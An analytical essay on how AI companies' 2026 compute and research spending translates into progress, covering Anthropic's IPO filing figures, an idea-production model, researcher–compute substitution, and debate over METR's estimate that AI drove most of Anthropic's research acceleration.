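OpenAI and Anthropic were each on course to spend about three or four times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. That money clearly buys larger training runs, but its effect on how quickly researchers discover better methods is much less certain. The available estimates allow for both poor and excellent returns. Spending also takes a long time to produce results, so much of the progress of 2026 probably came from money that companies committed in 2024 and 2025.

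### What companies spend on research

The largest figures in the news measure capital spending. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier. That money pays for buildings and chips that will last for years, and much of the capacity goes to cloud customers and other products. Google and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI says it isn't clear that their frontier laboratories use even half of that share. Adding capital spending to AI developers' spending would also count some chips twice, because Anthropic rents capacity that Google and Amazon paid to build.

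Research spending is what a developer pays for experiments, training runs and the people who design them. The best public source is Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. This breakdown comes from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which estimated the last two rows from the filing.

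| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The share of Anthropic's compute that goes to training, research and internal use rose from about half to two-thirds. This includes employees using Claude for any kind of work, so some of it isn't research. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to experiments and how much to final training runs.

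Compute is now the main cost of the business. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on it from January to September, out of $34.5 billion in operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). In all of 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on compute, which Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) describes as about three times the 2024 figure. Epoch AI's Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has grown more slowly than Anthropic's, at about threefold a year.

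Part of Anthropic's recent increase in spending reflects higher prices. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. According to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), $5.0 billion of this came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. The growth in spending therefore overstates how much the company's research capacity grew that quarter.

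OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on running models for users and $1 billion on research compute, which was spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. For 2026, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes, which Epoch AI says is roughly triple its 2025 budget. If these figures are right, research and development took a little over half of OpenAI's compute budget in 2025.

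Most research compute doesn't go into the models that companies release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that the final run is the last step in a long process that includes experiments at many scales. The same pattern holds at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A leading company has to pay to find out which of many plausible research directions work, whereas a follower can skip some of that by copying what succeeded. Experiments also tend to keep chips less busy than a final run does, so the same money can buy fewer operations, as Epoch AI notes.

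Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million by Epoch AI's estimate, and Anthropic had significantly fewer but probably more than a million. These rough totals include the chips that serve users.

### From a contract to a finished model

Money goes through several steps before it improves a model, and the first steps are slow. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. A record funding round is therefore weak evidence that research surged that year. Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.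 Anthropic states in the filing that customers want more compute than it has.

The next delay is between signing a contract and receiving working chips. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. By the autumn of 2026 its commitments totaled about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, but only $69.8 billion of that falls due in the year after September, and about half by the end of 2030. Hardly any of the $895.4 billion could have influenced a model released in 2026. Companies can get compute sooner by renting at short notice, but they pay higher prices, which hurt Anthropic's third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic expects to replace this short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes online.

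Once the chips are running, researchers can test an idea on a small model fairly quickly, but they need to test promising ideas at larger scales before using them in a frontier run. The largest pretraining runs take three to four months, and post-training and safety testing follow. Adding these stages to the 12 to 18 months it takes to get the chips gives roughly two years from contract to model.

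The delay between research effort and results is longer if a company stores up ideas, as OpenAI seems to have done before March 2026. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about AI's effect on technological progress in general, allows for fixed lags of a few years.

Hiring can be quicker than building data centers, but new researchers need chips too. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees across all jobs at the end of September, and its third-quarter compute bill comes to about $1.9 million per employee.

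### The idea-production model

Economists often represent research with an equation for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = kR^λA^(1−β).

Here A is the level of methods, such as the compute-equivalent gain over some old design. R is research input, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that depends on the units. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

(dA/dt)/A = kR^λA^(−β).

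The exponent λ reflects how much crowding reduces the benefit of extra research input. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the rate of progress. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. Secrecy probably lowers λ for the industry as a whole, because each company pays to rediscover what its rivals already know.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as methods improve. If β is 0, a constant research effort keeps A growing at the same percentage rate. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. A negative β would mean each discovery makes the next one easier.

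Suppose A starts at 1 and is growing at a rate that, if sustained, would multiply it by 2.7 in a year, close to the estimate from Ho and colleagues' regression. If β is 1 and research input stays constant, A rises by the same amount each year. The table shows what happens if a company doubles its research input at the start and keeps it at that level.

| | Input unchanged | Input doubled, λ = 1 | Input doubled, λ = 0.5 |
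|---|---|---|---|
| Initial growth rate, relative to no change | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| A after one year | 2 | 3 | 2.41 |
| A after three years | 4 | 7 | 5.24 |
| Eventual level, relative to no change | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

Doubling research input once gives a lasting lead but not a permanently higher growth rate. With λ at 0.5, the lead is 41 percent, although the research costs twice as much. The eventual lead is a factor of 2^(λ/β). If ideas got harder to find more slowly, with β at 0.5, the lead would be fourfold for λ = 1 and twofold for λ = 0.5.

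To keep methods improving at a steady percentage rate, a company has to keep increasing its research input. In that case,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R,

where both are continuous growth rates. For example, if λ/β is 0.5 and research input grows fourfold a year, methods improve 4^0.5, or twofold, a year. The ratio λ/β therefore summarizes how much progress growing investment buys, and it is easier to estimate than either exponent alone.

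### Estimates for AI and for other fields

The best-known estimates for other fields come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who set λ to 1 in their main calculations. The number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by the 2010s it took about 18 times as many researchers to sustain that pace. Research input had grown by about 7 percent a year and chip density by about 35 percent, which gives a β of about 0.2. They estimated a β of about 3.1 for productivity in the whole US economy.

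Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but λ/β is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the whole economy. Part of the difference comes from the choice of units. If engineers measured chips by the square root of density, β would double for the same history. An estimate for AI therefore has to specify whether A means compute-equivalent gain, benchmark scores or something else.

The main estimates for software are by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI. According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), these estimates leave open the possibility that λ exceeds β, in which case doubling research input would eventually more than double A. But the evidence is imperfect and varies across areas of software.

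Figures from earlier sections give a rough estimate of λ/β for language models. The ratio equals the logarithm of the yearly gain in methods divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research input, assuming both have been growing steadily. The table uses two growth rates for research input: the 1.8-fold rise in OpenAI's research compute from 2024 to 2025 and the threefold yearly trend in its total compute spending.

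| Estimate of progress in methods | Gain per year | λ/β if input grows 1.8-fold | λ/β if input grows 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 1.57 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, against an LSTM | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, by regression | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI, including post-training | 10 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

No single cell is very reliable, because the progress estimates cover the whole field over many years, while the spending figures come from one company over a short period. Staff numbers have probably grown more slowly than compute, which would raise the ratio. Chips have also become cheaper, so the number of operations has grown faster than spending, which would lower it.

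The two estimates based on controlled experiments put the ratio at about 0.4 to 1.3. At those values, doubling research input would eventually improve pretraining methods by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. That is enough to make research a good investment for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. It doesn't show that research is a better investment than a larger training run, because doubling a run's compute also doubles effective compute, without years of delay.

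### Whether researchers can replace compute

So far R has been a single quantity, but research needs both people and chips. A company can speed up by hiring if good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments. But if every idea takes a lot of computing to test, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and labor L into a single research effort,

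F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and when it is below 1 they are complements. The table shows what happens to research effort if a company hires ten times as many researchers of the same quality but gets no more compute, with equal weights on the two inputs.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
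|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No limit |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

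They then tried an alternative model that measures compute by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Each such experiment takes more compute as models get bigger. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

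The same history can support both answers. Suppose an operation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by buying 100 times as many operations per researcher. The estimated σ is then log 100/log 10, or 2. Now suppose frontier models have also become 100 times larger. Each researcher still has the same number of near-frontier experiments, even though each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages, so the estimated σ is 0.

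The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts include product and operations staff, and they inferred many of the wages from job postings and similar sources. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the version based on experiments, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

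The one-third ratio also fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. Much of the $3 billion that press reports labeled "training" probably paid for experiments. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates would change little, but an error that varied over time would bias them.

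One statistical reason to doubt the more optimistic result is that adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if the raw-compute version is correct. The history of the transformer is another reason for doubt, because researchers who could run only small tests would have badly underestimated its advantage over the LSTM. But Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the compute for one full-sized experiment could run a thousand tests. Researchers who got better at extrapolating would in effect be replacing compute with skill.

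Later work divides the problem more finely but doesn't measure σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats labor, compute for experiments, compute for running AI research agents and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. It leaves experimental compute out of its model but notes that this compute could be a strong complement to labor.

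Estimates from other industries would probably be misleading for AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets σ to 1 and gives labor a weight of 0.7, because pay makes up about 70 percent of research spending in US data. With that weight, ten times the researchers would give five times the research effort. At Anthropic, compute alone was more than half of all operating expenses in 2025 and 2026, so labor's weight should be much lower. With a weight of 0.3, ten times the researchers would only double the effort. Compute and researchers are most likely complements over a year or two, at least for methods whose value shows only at large scale.

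### What a slowdown in compute would do

If compute grew more slowly, companies would have smaller final training runs than planned and could run fewer experiments. The effect on final runs would be immediate, while the effect of running fewer experiments would build up over several years as fewer new methods became available.

Suppose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve 2.7-fold, so effective compute grows about 11-fold. In the idea-production model, if the growth rates of training compute and research input both halved, the growth rate of methods would eventually halve too. Effective compute would then grow only about 3.3-fold a year. This assumes that research input is mainly compute, or that researchers can't substitute for compute.

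If research input stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. In the earlier example with β = 1, methods would improve 2-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.33-fold in the third. With a smaller β, progress would slow more gradually.

Forethought's analysis of scale-dependent methods adds a third effect. Some methods help more in larger training runs, so a measured rate of progress in methods includes some of the benefit of scaling. That rate may not hold during a compute shortage.

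A company could protect its research for a while by taking chips away from users. Based on Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, moving all of its compute to training, research and internal use would have increased the compute for those uses by at most half and left the company with no product to sell. At growth rates of three- or fourfold a year, that increase would make up for only about four months of lost growth.

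### OpenAI's spending from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's recent history at first seems to be strong evidence against the model. Its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and its total compute spending roughly tripled each year. Measured by pretraining loss, this extra money bought very little progress, since the loss hardly fell between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025.

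But loss depends on the compute in the final run as well as on the methods, and OpenAI didn't spend its growing budget on ever larger final runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, probably because market pressure left too little time for a larger one. If the irreducible loss is 0.5, the effective compute behind OpenAI's pretraining rose three- to fivefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Dividing that increase by the change in actual compute gives the improvement in methods.

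| Compute in GPT-5.2's pretraining run, relative to GPT-4's | Implied improvement in methods |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 6- to 10-fold |
| The same | 3- to 5-fold |
| Three times as much | 1- to 1.7-fold |

OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to tell which row is correct. If the first is, research was quite productive and OpenAI used the gains to make models cheaper. If the last is, its pretraining research achieved little in 33 months.

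Much of the money also went into reasoning and other post-training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The time horizon of OpenAI's best model rose about 90-fold over the same period, mostly because of this work. The return on OpenAI's research would appear very poor if estimated from pretraining loss and excellent if estimated from time horizons, so a single number for A can't represent both.

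The delays also fit. If research spending takes about two years to improve models, the research OpenAI paid for in 2024 would have had its main effect in 2026, when its models' loss did fall steeply. The higher spending of 2026 can't explain that fall by itself. Even with λ at 1 and no increase in difficulty, tripling research input can at most triple the rate at which methods improve, but loss began to fall about seven times as fast. Larger final runs or a backlog of earlier research must account for the rest.

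This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the test, because an analyst who can choose the length of the delay and the measure of progress can make the model fit almost any history. The period is still evidence against the simplest version of the model, in which more research spending promptly lowers pretraining loss. The model also doesn't account for failures such as the trouble with larger pretraining runs that gw describes. Such failures may average out across an industry, but they dominate a single company's record.

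### Small gains and rare breakthroughs

The idea-production model treats progress as a smooth flow, so it can't show whether investment produces many refinements or an occasional breakthrough like the transformer. A research director with a model to release next spring will usually choose refinements, because their gains are more predictable. Suppose one experiment has a 50 percent chance of finding a 5 percent gain in efficiency, while another, at the same cost, has a 2 percent chance of finding a threefold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two are worth about the same on average. But a company that runs ten of the first kind can expect a total gain of about 28 percent, if the gains multiply, while one that runs ten of the second has an 82 percent chance of finding nothing.

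Competition also discourages spending on new designs. If rivals can copy a design within months, the company that paid for all the failed attempts keeps only a short lead. Small gains in data and training are often easier to keep secret because they aren't recognizable in the product.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from different refinements overlap, so refinements have diminishing returns of their own. A company that finds twice as many refinements will therefore gain less than the sum of their separate benefits, measured on a logarithmic scale.

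More money should still raise the chance of a breakthrough. If that chance is 10 percent a year and twice as much research means twice as many independent attempts, it rises to 19 percent. If the attempts overlap, so that twice as much research yields only 1.41 times as many independent ones, it rises to about 14 percent. The lower figure fits the record since 2018 better. Research spending has grown enormously, but no new architecture has met the strict test and only mixture-of-experts meets the looser one. Either new architectures have become much harder to find or most of the money has gone into improving the transformer. Both are probably true, but a company could choose to spend its money differently.

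Large budgets help reveal designs whose advantage appears only at scale, but the cost of near-frontier experiments also discourages companies from trying new designs. A team that can run only a few such experiments a year is likely to use them to test changes to the model it already plans to release. Start-ups such as Core Automation and Pathway are willing to abandon the transformer but have not yet tested a replacement at frontier scale.

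The investment of 2026 therefore probably bought mostly scale and small gains, along with a somewhat better chance of a breakthrough in later years. Even if it has already funded the experiment that leads to an architecture as important as the transformer, going from contract to finished model takes two years, so the result is unlikely to have appeared in a product by December.

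## Separating the effect of investment from AI's own help with research

Part of what AI companies spent on research in 2026 paid for AI systems that did some of the research. Progress could therefore speed up without a much larger budget or any single important idea, and comparing spending with results would attribute to money some of the progress that AI made possible. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. METR estimates that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. The evidence that progress sped up is good, but most of the evidence for the 80 percent figure is secret, and other explanations fit the public data.

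### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time employees working inside Anthropic to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR published its answers on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR the benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures for training compute and its records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, counts of merged code and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to Mowshowitz, who quotes METR at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in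 which AI builds better AI).

In return, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Readers would need this material to separate the causes. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster.

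METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a reputation for fast progress might help it do so. But METR's conclusions went further than Anthropic's own. METR said the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's staff also wrote in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

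### How much faster the models improved

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

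Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Epoch's own index gives a similar result for the industry, since its top score rose about 1.5 times as fast in 2026 as before.

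More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI guards against this in one version of its analysis by drawing a line between successive record scores instead of holding the score flat until the next release. The concern applies to Anthropic, which Todd notes released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos two months later.

Mythos makes it harder to tell whether AI research has sped up. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer, redraws METR's graph in several ways and puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Given METR's ratio, the earlier rate was about 15. A year at the old rate plus a single jump of 14 points, perhaps from one unusually large model, would end at the same score as a year at the new rate. The difference matters because a one-time jump would not raise growth in later years, as faster research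 would.

When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. A jump therefore explains part of the apparent acceleration but probably not all of it. dprkay guesses that Anthropic improved at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the rate only recently. The change in slope could also be partly noise, because the errors on individual scores are large.

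All these figures concern tasks that software or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledges the speedup might not extend to "messy" tasks. METR estimates a doubling overall, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

### What the 80 percent means

METR estimates that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, not 80 percent of the progress itself. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI's help, the rate would have been about 1.2. AI therefore accounts for 0.72 out of 1.9, or 38 percent of current progress. The average for the year is probably lower, because METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

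The 80 percent is a judgment, not the output of a published calculation. METR reached it partly by elimination. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. A hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup but couldn't explain why it lasted, according to Luisa Rodriguez's account in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

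This kind of argument works only if the list of alternatives is complete, and hiring can happen gradually rather than in a single spree. dprkay points out that 2 of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher's "favored interpretation" was a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. People with full access to the data therefore disagreed about the main cause.

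The other evidence comes from informal Slack polls, in which employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and more productive employees don't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

A model by Ryan Greenblatt shows how large the productivity gain would have to be. It makes the rate of software progress proportional to

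(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With compute held fixed, a 12-fold gain in labor would raise the rate 3.9-fold, more than METR's highest plausible figure. A 2.4-fold gain would be enough to raise the rate from 1.2 to 1.9, as METR's 80 percent implies. But the index also rises when developers use more training compute, and METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up. Software would therefore have to account for the whole increase in the rate. If training compute had supplied half of the earlier progress, this would require a 3.7-fold gain in productivity.

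Thomas Kwa of METR gives the most direct argument for a gain in this range. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. The gain in research is smaller than the gain in code because research also depends on other work. In a simple model where output is proportional to code^s × (other work)^(1−s), eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output when s is one half, and 2 times when s is one third. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI-written code could easily be longer than it needs to be.

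Greenblatt doubted that Mythos made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he proposes interviewing employees who have thought carefully about the question. He would also account for low-value tasks that people take on only because AI makes them easy.

An experiment would be better, but it is hard to run. In August 2025 METR started a new study of how AI affects developers' productivity, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks this biases the measured speedup downward, since the developers who benefit most from AI are the least willing to participate. It also suspects that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed who signed up.

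### Whether Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has an explanation for the faster progress that doesn't depend on AI helping with research. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company may have sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did later.

An earlier speedup supports this explanation. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on Epoch's index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, when AI could contribute little to research, so a doubling can happen without AI causing it. The explanation also fits METR's lower figure for all developers. If rivals had sped up before October 2025, including them would raise the earlier rate and make the later speedup look smaller. METR lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic as a reason its estimate could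 be too high.

METR's finding about training compute is evidence against the theory, but it isn't decisive, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster. METR had figures for each type of training, so it may have checked for this, but the public version doesn't settle whether it happened. The timing is also a problem for the theory. Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so reinforcement learning would have to have increased much more later that year.

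The theory also can't explain why OpenAI's models improved faster in 2026, since OpenAI had made the change long before. But OpenAI's recovery in pretraining could explain that, and the two companies may have sped up for different reasons.

METR and nostalgebraist agree more than a reader would expect from the headline numbers. METR accepts that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. They mainly disagree about what kept progress fast through October 2026, and METR has seen much more of the evidence on that question than its critics have.

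### Whether compute for experiments deserves more credit

Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI made researchers more productive but thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute for the tests. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from research compute. Counting the extra research compute separately, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent.

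Greenblatt's equation shows how this could happen. If AI doubles research labor and the company also doubles research compute, the rate of progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent to AI. With compute unchanged, labor would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the rate.

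Anthropic's accounts support part of this argument. Its compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But compute was already growing quickly, and steady growth can't by itself explain an acceleration. Anthropic's total compute spending roughly tripled in 2025 and then grew 3.8-fold between those two half-years, which is only somewhat faster.

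Whether to attribute the extra compute to AI or to investment depends on why Anthropic bought it. If the company bought it because AI had made researchers more productive, the purchase would not have happened without AI, and both the compute and the productivity gains could fairly be attributed to AI. But Anthropic orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have committed to much of the 2026 supply before the large productivity gains, and that part should be attributed to investment.

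AI's help also costs money. Citing OpenAI's figures, dprkay writes that a researcher at the company's 90th percentile for token use was using $7,500 of tokens a day in mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days that comes to almost $1.9 million, though dprkay assumes the true cost may be a tenth of the list price. A company with less money could not have bought the same help, so AI assistance is partly a new way for investment to produce progress.

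### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions for 2027, and Anthropic already has some of the data needed to test them.

| Explanation for the speedup | What should happen next | Most useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help with research | Progress speeds up further as models improve | Gains in each research area, compared with its use of AI |
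| Late reinforcement learning | Anthropic's pace settles near its rivals' | Separate efficiency records for pretraining and reinforcement learning |
| More compute for experiments | Progress slows if growth in this compute slows | Improvement per unit of experimental compute |
| One unusually large model | Growth returns to the old rate | Index scores plotted against training compute |

Late reinforcement learning would be a strong explanation if only reinforcement learning methods at Anthropic began improving faster, but a poor one if pretraining methods also began improving twice as fast. METR saw records of the efficiency of both, but Anthropic redacted the estimates.

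Continued acceleration would be better evidence for AI's help than a slowdown would be against it. Even if AI is the main cause of the acceleration today, a shortage of compute or data could still slow progress. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion. Reinforcement learning may reach a limit sooner, since dprkay thinks its share of training compute is already too high to double again.

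Until such data appear, 40 to 80 percent is a reasonable range for AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration in October 2026. Tadepalli's argument supports the lower end, and METR's judgment supports the upper end. nostalgebraist's explanation, if correct, would put the share below 40 percent. These estimates apply only to Anthropic, and the public efficiency records that METR studied showed no clear speedup as of August.

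### Choosing experiments better than experts

AI can speed up research by writing code faster, but it would make a larger difference by choosing better experiments. Until recently, most of the evidence was about AI carrying out work that people had planned. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

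*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), tests how well people and models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. They design the experiments and draw conclusions from them, but a fixed coding agent runs them, so programming skill matters little. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best expert attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently, needing about 43 percent as much for the same progress. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

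The comparison is demanding because Opus 5.5 had to beat the best of several attempts, not an average expert. Experimental compute is one of the scarcest inputs at a frontier company. If the advantage carried over fully to a company's own research, software progress would be about 1.45 times as fast with the same chips, according to Greenblatt's equation.

The result is unlikely to carry over fully to research at an AI company. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, whereas a research director has to decide which problems are worth years of work and when to give up on them. The recruited experts may also have known the tasks less well than a company's researchers know their own systems. Eight tasks are too few to represent a field, and efficiency on small experiments doesn't show whether a model can predict what will work at frontier scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much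 smaller on tiny models than on large ones, so a good judge of small experiments could still have undervalued it.

*TasteVal* therefore shows that AI can make good decisions within a research project, but not that it can run a research program. In METR's interviews, Anthropic's staff similarly described AI mainly as an assistant that could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though they saw "signs of life."

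### AI as a source of new architectures

OpenAI attributes only part of the faster fall in its pretraining loss to automation, and its researchers credited people with the core ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra. AI is therefore unlikely to have discovered a new architecture that drove OpenAI's progress in 2026.

Jakub Pachocki expects that to change, with AI finding many advances in pretraining as early as 2027. OpenAI's official goal is to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Such extrapolations assume that AI will improve at choosing research directions as steadily as it has at shorter tasks.

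Pretraining could see many advances without a new architecture. Better data, better optimizers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text would fulfill Pachocki's forecast. AI may even produce such refinements first, because it learns and searches most easily where a quick test gives a clear score. A quick test on a small model would miss a design that looks ordinary at that size but excellent in a huge model.

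AI makes unusual designs easier to try. A new architecture usually has to compete with transformer software that engineers have spent years making fast. If agents can write equally fast code for a new design in days, researchers can compare it fairly with a transformer and abandon bad ideas sooner. They could also use AI to revisit old proposals that nobody had time to test properly.

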